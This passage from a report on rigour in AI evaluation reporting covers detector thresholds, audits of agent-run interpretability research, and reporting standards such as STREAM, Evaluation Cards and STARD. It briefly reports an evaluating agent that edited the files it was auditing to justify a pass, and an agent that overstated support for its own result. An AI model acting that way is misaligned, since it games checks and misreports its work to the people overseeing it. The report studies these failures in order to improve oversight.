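Each column covers 200 trials. Some of this shift may be sensible caution, since a terrible test result can be a good reason to distrust an experiment. But choosing the candidate with the best test result inflates that result, just as choosing a threshold on the evaluation set does. A reader could detect this from a log of all five candidates, but not from the winner alone.

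### Dated decisions

A log should also record when the team made the decisions that affect the result, above all the threshold, the exclusions and the main measure. With three possible thresholds, two exclusion rules and four measures, a team has 24 results to choose from. The Sieve team's decisions might look like this:

- 3 August: the main measure is the TPR over all prompts sent, at a nominal FPR of 1%.
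- 12 August: the threshold is 62, from run r-0398.
- 14 August: run r-0417, the main test.
- 16 August: exclude 20 prompts that are not in English.

The first two decisions came before the test, so the TPR of 81.6% is the planned result. The published 85.0% departs from the plan, which counts all prompts sent. If Sieve had flagged eight of the 20 foreign-language prompts, excluding them would give 196 / 230, or 85.2%. The exclusion may be reasonable for a detector meant for English, but the team made it after seeing the results. The report should therefore label the 85.2% as exploratory and also give the planned figure. Testing the detector on new English prompts would show whether the higher rate holds.

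Dates can also show that a team didn't cherry-pick its results. Luo and colleagues gave the research systems two equally valid accuracy measures and added errors to the test labels that lowered one or the other. When the prompt listed the shape-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs. That measure gave the more favorable result in ten of those runs, but the logs showed that the system had chosen it while planning, before it had any results, so it wasn't cherry-picking. When the other measure came first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs. Choosing a measure by its place in a list is a poor method, but it is a different fault from choosing the one with the better result.

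Anyone can change the date on a file or a commit, so a date is more convincing if someone outside the team can confirm it. The team can register its plan publicly before the test. If the plan has to stay private, the team can publish a hash of it and release the plan later, so that readers can check that the two match. A match proves that the plan existed by the date the hash was published, but a team could publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that fits the results. Readers could notice this if there were a public list of all the team's hashes.

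### What auditors find in the records

Bai and colleagues examined 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability. An AI agent produced 20 of them. Ten of these repeated published findings, and ten explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten projects were repositories by human researchers. A second agent read the plans, code and reports, ran the code and filled in a checklist. It evaluated each project three times, and a project failed a check if it failed in any of the three evaluations.

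Five of the checks concern consistency:

| Check | Projects that failed |
|---|---|
| Conclusions match the results recorded in the notebook | 3% |
| The code carries out every step of the plan | 23% |
| The effects are large enough to matter | 7% |
| Key choices and conclusions have a justification | 23% |
| The main results come with error bars or a statistical test | 80% |

(The 3% follows from the other four rates and the overall average of 27.3%.)

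The paper's headline result is that 80% of projects had at least one failure of "coherence", but missing error bars account for most of these failures. Only one project in 30 failed the check on whether its conclusions matched its recorded results. That project was apparently an agent's study of how GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence. The agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, but the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means that on average it favoured the wrong name.

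More than 90% of projects had at least one failure of reproducibility. An error in a single block of code was enough to count, and the agents often fixed such errors in the next block, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the findings are wrong. Some failures were more serious. One human-written repository, for a paper on removing concepts from language models, had no code for the paper's probe experiments or its tests of resistance to attack, so nobody could recompute or rerun those results.

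The evaluating agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and 51 they had missed. When the team took away the code, or let the agent read it but not run it, average agreement fell to about 45%, and the agent gave too many projects failing marks. One expert had criticized a project for switching to another model without explanation, but the code showed that it switched only if the first model failed to load.

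Only one expert reviewed each project, and all three experts helped write the paper, so the agreement figures are less certain than they look. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours per project, and 3.35 hours on those by human researchers. The agent usually took less than half an hour on projects by AI agents and about an hour on those by human researchers.

Luo and colleagues measured the value of logs more directly. They had a language model look for four kinds of fault in papers by the two research systems, first with the paper alone and then with the paper, logs and code. For each fault they used 200 examples, half of which had it:

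| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | FPR, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42.0% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22.0% |
| Misusing measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29.0% |
| Selecting on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did no better than chance. Adding logs and code raised the share of faults it caught from 47.0% to 78.3% and its F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. The researchers added both at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They also had to insert some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

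The remaining false positives are a problem for journals. If 10% of papers had a particular fault, only about 22% of the flags for it would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason for a person to look at the logs, but a very poor reason to reject a paper. This test used an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but no model can find a run that the paper doesn't mention.

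Graders of automated research also look at the records as well as the final answer. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, asked three AI systems to reproduce claims from 16 interpretability papers. The systems received only the claim, without the paper or its code, so this was replication. Three human experts and two language models graded each attempt on four dimensions:

- Data usage, including whether the training and test data overlapped.
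- Experimental design, including whether a causal claim rested on a real intervention.
- Execution, including whether the system had silently switched to a smaller dataset or fewer models.
- Analysis, including whether every reported result led back to an actual output file.

The human experts gave Mechanist, the authors' own system, between 83.3% and 92.2% on the four dimensions. These scores were roughly 9% to 13% higher than those for Claude Code, a general coding agent, and the gaps were smaller in the language models' grades. The experts were grading how careful the work was, so 92.2% for execution doesn't mean 92.2% of the claims were true. Many attempts by the third system, an earlier automated scientist, never got beyond a minimal program because of practical problems such as missing software. Without the logs, a reader could mistake such a failure for evidence against the original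 claim.

### Why teams withhold logs, and what they can release instead

The simplest objection to sharing logs is the storage they need. Inspect logs can reach several gigabytes, although the compressed format takes up about an eighth of the space of plain text, and recent versions have made logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller again. Most readers don't need the whole log, because a small file with an ID, label, score and verdict for each item is enough to recompute every rate in a table. Somebody also has to organize the records and answer questions about them, and the time this takes is a bigger burden than storage.

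Privacy is harder to protect when a test uses student essays or real chatbot conversations, because the writers never agreed to publish them. The team can remove names, but the text may still identify its author. If the team leaves out the text entirely, readers can still check the counts but can't judge whether the labels were right.

Logs can also be dangerous. A log of successful jailbreaks shows attackers which prompts work, and the model's replies may contain harmful instructions. Logs may also contain passwords, which is why Inspect leaves out the private web addresses it uses for notifications. UK AISI warns readers that recalculating some custom metrics runs code from the file named in the log, so they should allow this only for logs they trust.

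Publishing the test items can spoil the test, because developers may then train on them, deliberately or not. A team can publish a sample of the items and keep the rest private until it retires the test.

A team can publish the hash of a file that it keeps private. An auditor who later gets access to the file can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was correct to begin with. For short items such as prompts, the team should add a secret random string before calculating the hash, because otherwise outsiders could confirm a guess by hashing it themselves.

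An outside auditor could read the complete logs under a confidentiality agreement, recompute the main figures and publish a list of the ones that matched. Auditors should work on read-only copies, especially if they use AI agents. In early tests by Bai and colleagues, the evaluating agent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team then restricted the agent's access and used version control to detect changes.

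## Which published standards cover these practices, and are they followed?

No published standard for AI evaluations fully covers all four practices. Most are written for tests of what a model can do, such as answering chemistry questions, and these tests have no detector and so no threshold to fit. The closest match for detectors comes from medicine, where researchers have argued about thresholds for decades.

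### What the main documents cover

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, and a model report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Some criteria are alternatives, so a report that uses a model to grade the answers and compares the scores with people's has to meet 23 of the 28.

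The criterion on test items is typical. A report has to state how many questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, the report earns full credit only if it also states the length of the original test and how the developer chose the questions.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators report the context of an evaluation: who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It refers evaluators to more specialized guides for the details of each method.

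*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines existing records about models and benchmarks, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It links every score to the metric and the exact part of the benchmark behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. Readers who saw only "MATH" wouldn't know which problems the score covered.

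Governments have published guidance too. NIST released a draft on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The draft is separate from the statistical report by Keller and colleagues discussed earlier. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a November request for comments on another draft, which covers uplift studies, or studies that measure how much AI helps people do a task. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that the centre responsible for this work, formerly CAISI, is now called CAISSI.

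The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on NIST's January draft and is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It still linked to that draft, not a final version.

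The last document in the comparison is STARD, a checklist that an international group of researchers and journal editors wrote for studies of medical tests. Its current version dates from 2015.

| Document | Separate data for the threshold | Denominators | Model and conditions | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Omits | Requires the number of items and runs | Requires | Omits |
| Audit cards | Omits | Leaves to other guides | Recommends stating what was tested and with what access | Not among its six features |
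| Evaluation Cards | Recommends documenting data splits | Recommends naming the exact split and metric | Recommends | Recommends |
| International network | Recommends separate data for tuning prompts and settings | Recommends recording the number of trials and how they were combined | Recommends | Recommends keeping them |
| STARD | Requires the cut-off, the reason for it and whether it was chosen in advance | Requires participant counts and a table of results | Requires a description of the test | Omits, but asks where to find the study protocol |

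"Requires" here means that a report must include the item to comply with the document. None of these documents is legally binding. STARD comes closest to being mandatory, because some medical journals make authors submit the completed checklist.

AI developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also take on obligations. The international network notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These goals are sensible, but they don't specify which numbers to report. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 governance frameworks, including laws and company policies, and found that most gave little guidance on rigorous reporting.

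### How well they fit a detector

A report could get full marks under STREAM and still describe a detector whose threshold came from the evaluation set, because no criterion covers this. STREAM does apply the same principle to a model's overall score, requiring developers to state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before running the test. In one example, a score below 60% on a laboratory quiz is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skills. If the report doesn't say when the developer chose 60%, readers can't rule out that the developer chose it after seeing a score of 58%.

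The international network gets closer to the problem. It recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets with no items in common:

1. Two to five items for trying things out by hand.
2. A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished.

It calls tuning on the evaluation data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. This would also be good advice for detectors, with "threshold" in place of "prompts and settings".

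The percentages are less helpful. If a quarter of a 200-question benchmark is used for evaluation, a model that gets 25 of those 50 questions right has a 95% Wilson interval of 37% to 63%. With all 200 questions and the same success rate, the interval would be 43% to 57%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator with few items would do better to tune on a small set and keep most of the items for the final test.

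The network also recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of any judge's decisions, along with the model version, the provider and the code commit. It recommends that evaluators label each log as coming from debugging, development or the final test. But evaluators can follow this advice without publishing the records, so readers benefit only if someone outside the team gets access to them.

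The document excludes tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. It therefore gives no rules for attack success rates, although its advice to state how results from repeated tries are combined would be useful for them.

### What medical testing requires

STARD has 30 items, and several of them deal directly with the problems described in this report's earlier sections on thresholds and denominators. Authors have to:

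- define the cut-off, explain it, and state whether they chose it in advance or while exploring the data;
- show how many participants entered the study and what happened to them, using a diagram;
- explain how they handled missing and unclear results;
- print a table of test results against true conditions, and give confidence intervals for the accuracy figures.

For a jailbreak detector, the "participants" would be prompts, and the diagram would give the counts of collected, removed and unscored prompts described earlier.

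Under STARD, a team can choose the best threshold using its own test data, as long as it labels the choice exploratory. That is reasonable for a reporting standard, because readers who see the label know that the reported accuracy is probably too high.

STARD-AI, an extension of STARD for AI, appeared in 2025 and added or changed 18 items. These cover the data, the AI system and its evaluation, and whether the system works less well for some groups of people. STARD-AI applies to AI that diagnoses patients, so it doesn't cover detectors of AI-written essays, but most of the items would need little more than a change of vocabulary to fit them.

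### The Workado case

A false accuracy claim can break the law even where no reporting standard applies. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Workado, a company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

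The complaint suggests that the figures were so far apart because of how the detector was trained. Workado had said it developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. The detector could have been highly accurate on academic abstracts, but customers were checking other kinds of text.

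The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years.

The order legally requires the company to keep its evidence, which is close to the practice of keeping logs. But it binds only that company and doesn't prescribe a test. Another seller could advertise "98% accurate" based on a test set of its choice, and readers would still need the false-positive rate, the kind of text and the number of items to know what the claim meant.

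### How complete are developers' reports?

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Some were developers' model cards and papers, and others came from outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI institute. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine topics, with 2 for thorough reporting, and the average score was 0.86.

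Reports did best on limitations (1.30), what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15). They did worst on access and resources (0.35) and on how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Only seven of the 20 reports included any information about access, and none covered it thoroughly. Access matters because an evaluator who can test a model only with its safeguards on may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

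Reporting also varied within companies. Four documents from Google DeepMind averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, so a company that can write a detailed report doesn't always do so. The grades measure only how much each report disclosed. The newest of these reports came out in early 2025, so the grades don't show whether later reports are better.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a detail that matters. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, it replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but scores on the two versions aren't comparable, so a report has to describe the change as well as name the benchmark.

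Research papers have similar gaps. Pattnayak and Bhatia, in *ReproEvalCard*, checked 55 papers on systems that combine a language model with other steps, such as searching documents or using tools, and found that 75% lacked controls for randomness. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of disclosure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the model. This was a pilot with one auditor and very few papers, but the difference is plausible because agent tests have more settings to report.

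### What Evaluation Cards found

The largest survey is the one behind Evaluation Cards. Reuel and colleagues analyzed 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 reported results. (That is the count in the abstract, while the body of the paper gives 101,955.) They found three main gaps:

- Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.
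- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for.
- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

The first gap is larger in developers' records than in outsiders'. For 180 pairs that both reported, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records included 16.6% of them on average.

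These figures describe the records in the project's database, which come from evaluation software, leaderboards and contributors. A setting can appear in the original paper but not on the leaderboard that the project copied. A developer with 0% may therefore have published its settings, although anyone who relies on the leaderboard won't see them. Some settings may also not apply, since certain models don't let users choose a temperature.

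The 10.7% needs even more caution. It is equivalent to three of the 28 fields the researchers looked for. Much of the benchmark documentation comes from cards that another project generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore probably had no card, and its low score may partly reflect that project's limited coverage. Volunteers have to fill in one of the fields that were empty for every benchmark, which records whether the benchmark is still maintained.

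The paper's rate of disagreement also depends heavily on the denominator. Among pairs with scores from more than one party, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Among 181 groups in which different organizations had reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) had scores that differed by that much. The first figure is probably so much lower because most of the pairs had no two scores on the same metric to compare. The second is therefore more informative about how often organizations disagree, but it is based on far fewer cases. Some of the differences will be due to chance, since the threshold is the same for a benchmark with 50 questions as for one with 5,000.

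The project's website gives a less extreme figure than the paper. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of results leave at least one setting undisclosed. The page is undated and covers 134,652 results. The difference may come from the added results or a change in the rules, so it isn't evidence that developers have improved.

None of these surveys checked whether detectors' thresholds were set on separate data. The evidence is therefore strongest on missing settings, and we don't know how common the threshold problems described in earlier sections are.

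### Guidelines for interpretability

Interpretability has no equivalent of STREAM. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop one gradually, because researchers don't yet agree on what counts as good practice. Their proposal has three parts:

1. A shared website where researchers post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and small follow-up results, and revise them at any time.
2. Guidelines based on what turns out to be useful on the site, with experts checking them.
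3. A system that records which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each claim depends on.

Suppose a paper reports a circuit that a language model uses to add numbers. Someone tests it with different altered prompts, finds that half of the circuit disappears, and posts the result. Two others find the same problem in other circuits. The community then adds a guideline to test every circuit with several kinds of altered prompt. The record of dependencies lists four later papers that relied on the original circuit, so their readers know to be careful.

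Much of this checking already happens, but the results end up in chat servers, social media threads and private messages, where few people find them and some get deleted. Collecting them in one place would help even without an agreed guideline. Lan and colleagues list some broad guidelines, such as following up a probe with an intervention, checking whether a feature misses examples of its concept, and testing steering on varied benchmarks.

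The platform's weak point is that it depends on contributors, and replicating someone else's circuit takes time and earns little credit. If few people contribute, untested claims on the site would look as if they had survived scrutiny. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform needs active users, and they say that nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. They cite successful standards in biology, medicine and software engineering, but success in those fields doesn't show that interpretability researchers would take part.

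### Objections to standards

One objection to setting a standard now is that evaluation methods change quickly, so it could lock in practices that turn out to be wrong. This is a good argument against prescribing methods, such as requiring every team to use the logit difference, but a much weaker one against requiring teams to state which measure they used, since readers will need that information whichever measure the field adopts. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" and expect to revise it, and Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimum requirements.

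Following the standards also takes work. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms and checklists duplicate effort and that developers have historically not adopted this kind of documentation widely. They therefore collect information automatically, though software can't recover settings, such as temperature, that nobody recorded. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. The international network says it is still an open question which practices small evaluators should put first. The exact model version and the counts behind each rate seem like good candidates, since both are easy to record during the test and sometimes impossible to recover later.

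A developer can claim to comply with a standard while disclosing little, for example by answering "Does the report describe how the test was developed?" with a vague paragraph. McCaslin and colleagues make empty answers easier to spot by using narrower questions, such as whether the report describes the experience of the people who wrote the test. A total score can still mislead. A report loses one point for leaving out the exact model version and one point for leaving out predictions about future models, although the first omission does far more damage to the result. Evaluation Cards avoid this by listing what is missing without giving a grade. The list is also harder to game, though readers in a hurry may prefer a grade.

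A report can also satisfy every item in a standard and still describe a bad experiment. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this limit for STREAM, and Logullo and colleagues described the same one for medical checklists.

The most serious objection is that some details are dangerous to publish. A sample question from a test about biological weapons could help someone make a weapon. STREAM lets a developer leave out such details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. This is a sensible compromise for rare cases, but it depends on the party being independent, and the 20 reports disclosed least about how evaluators are chosen and paid.

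### Do checklists improve reporting?

The best evidence comes from medicine and suggests that checklists help modestly. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations of CONSORT, a reporting checklist for clinical trials, covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed the checklist published more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between journals, and journals that endorse checklists may also have stricter editors.

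The results for STARD are similar. Korevaar, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, counted how many of the original checklist's 25 items appeared in papers from major journals. The average was 11.9 in 2000, before the checklist existed; 13.6 in 2004, just after it came out; and 15.3 in 2012. Reporting might have improved without STARD. The average paper still left out almost ten items nine years after the checklist came out.

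Reporting changed faster in machine learning. In 2019 the NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to share their code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from just under 50% in 2018 to nearly 75% in 2019. Because the checklist and the policy were introduced together, we can't tell how much each contributed. Authors had to complete the checklist to submit a paper, whereas developers can release a model without completing STREAM or an audit card.
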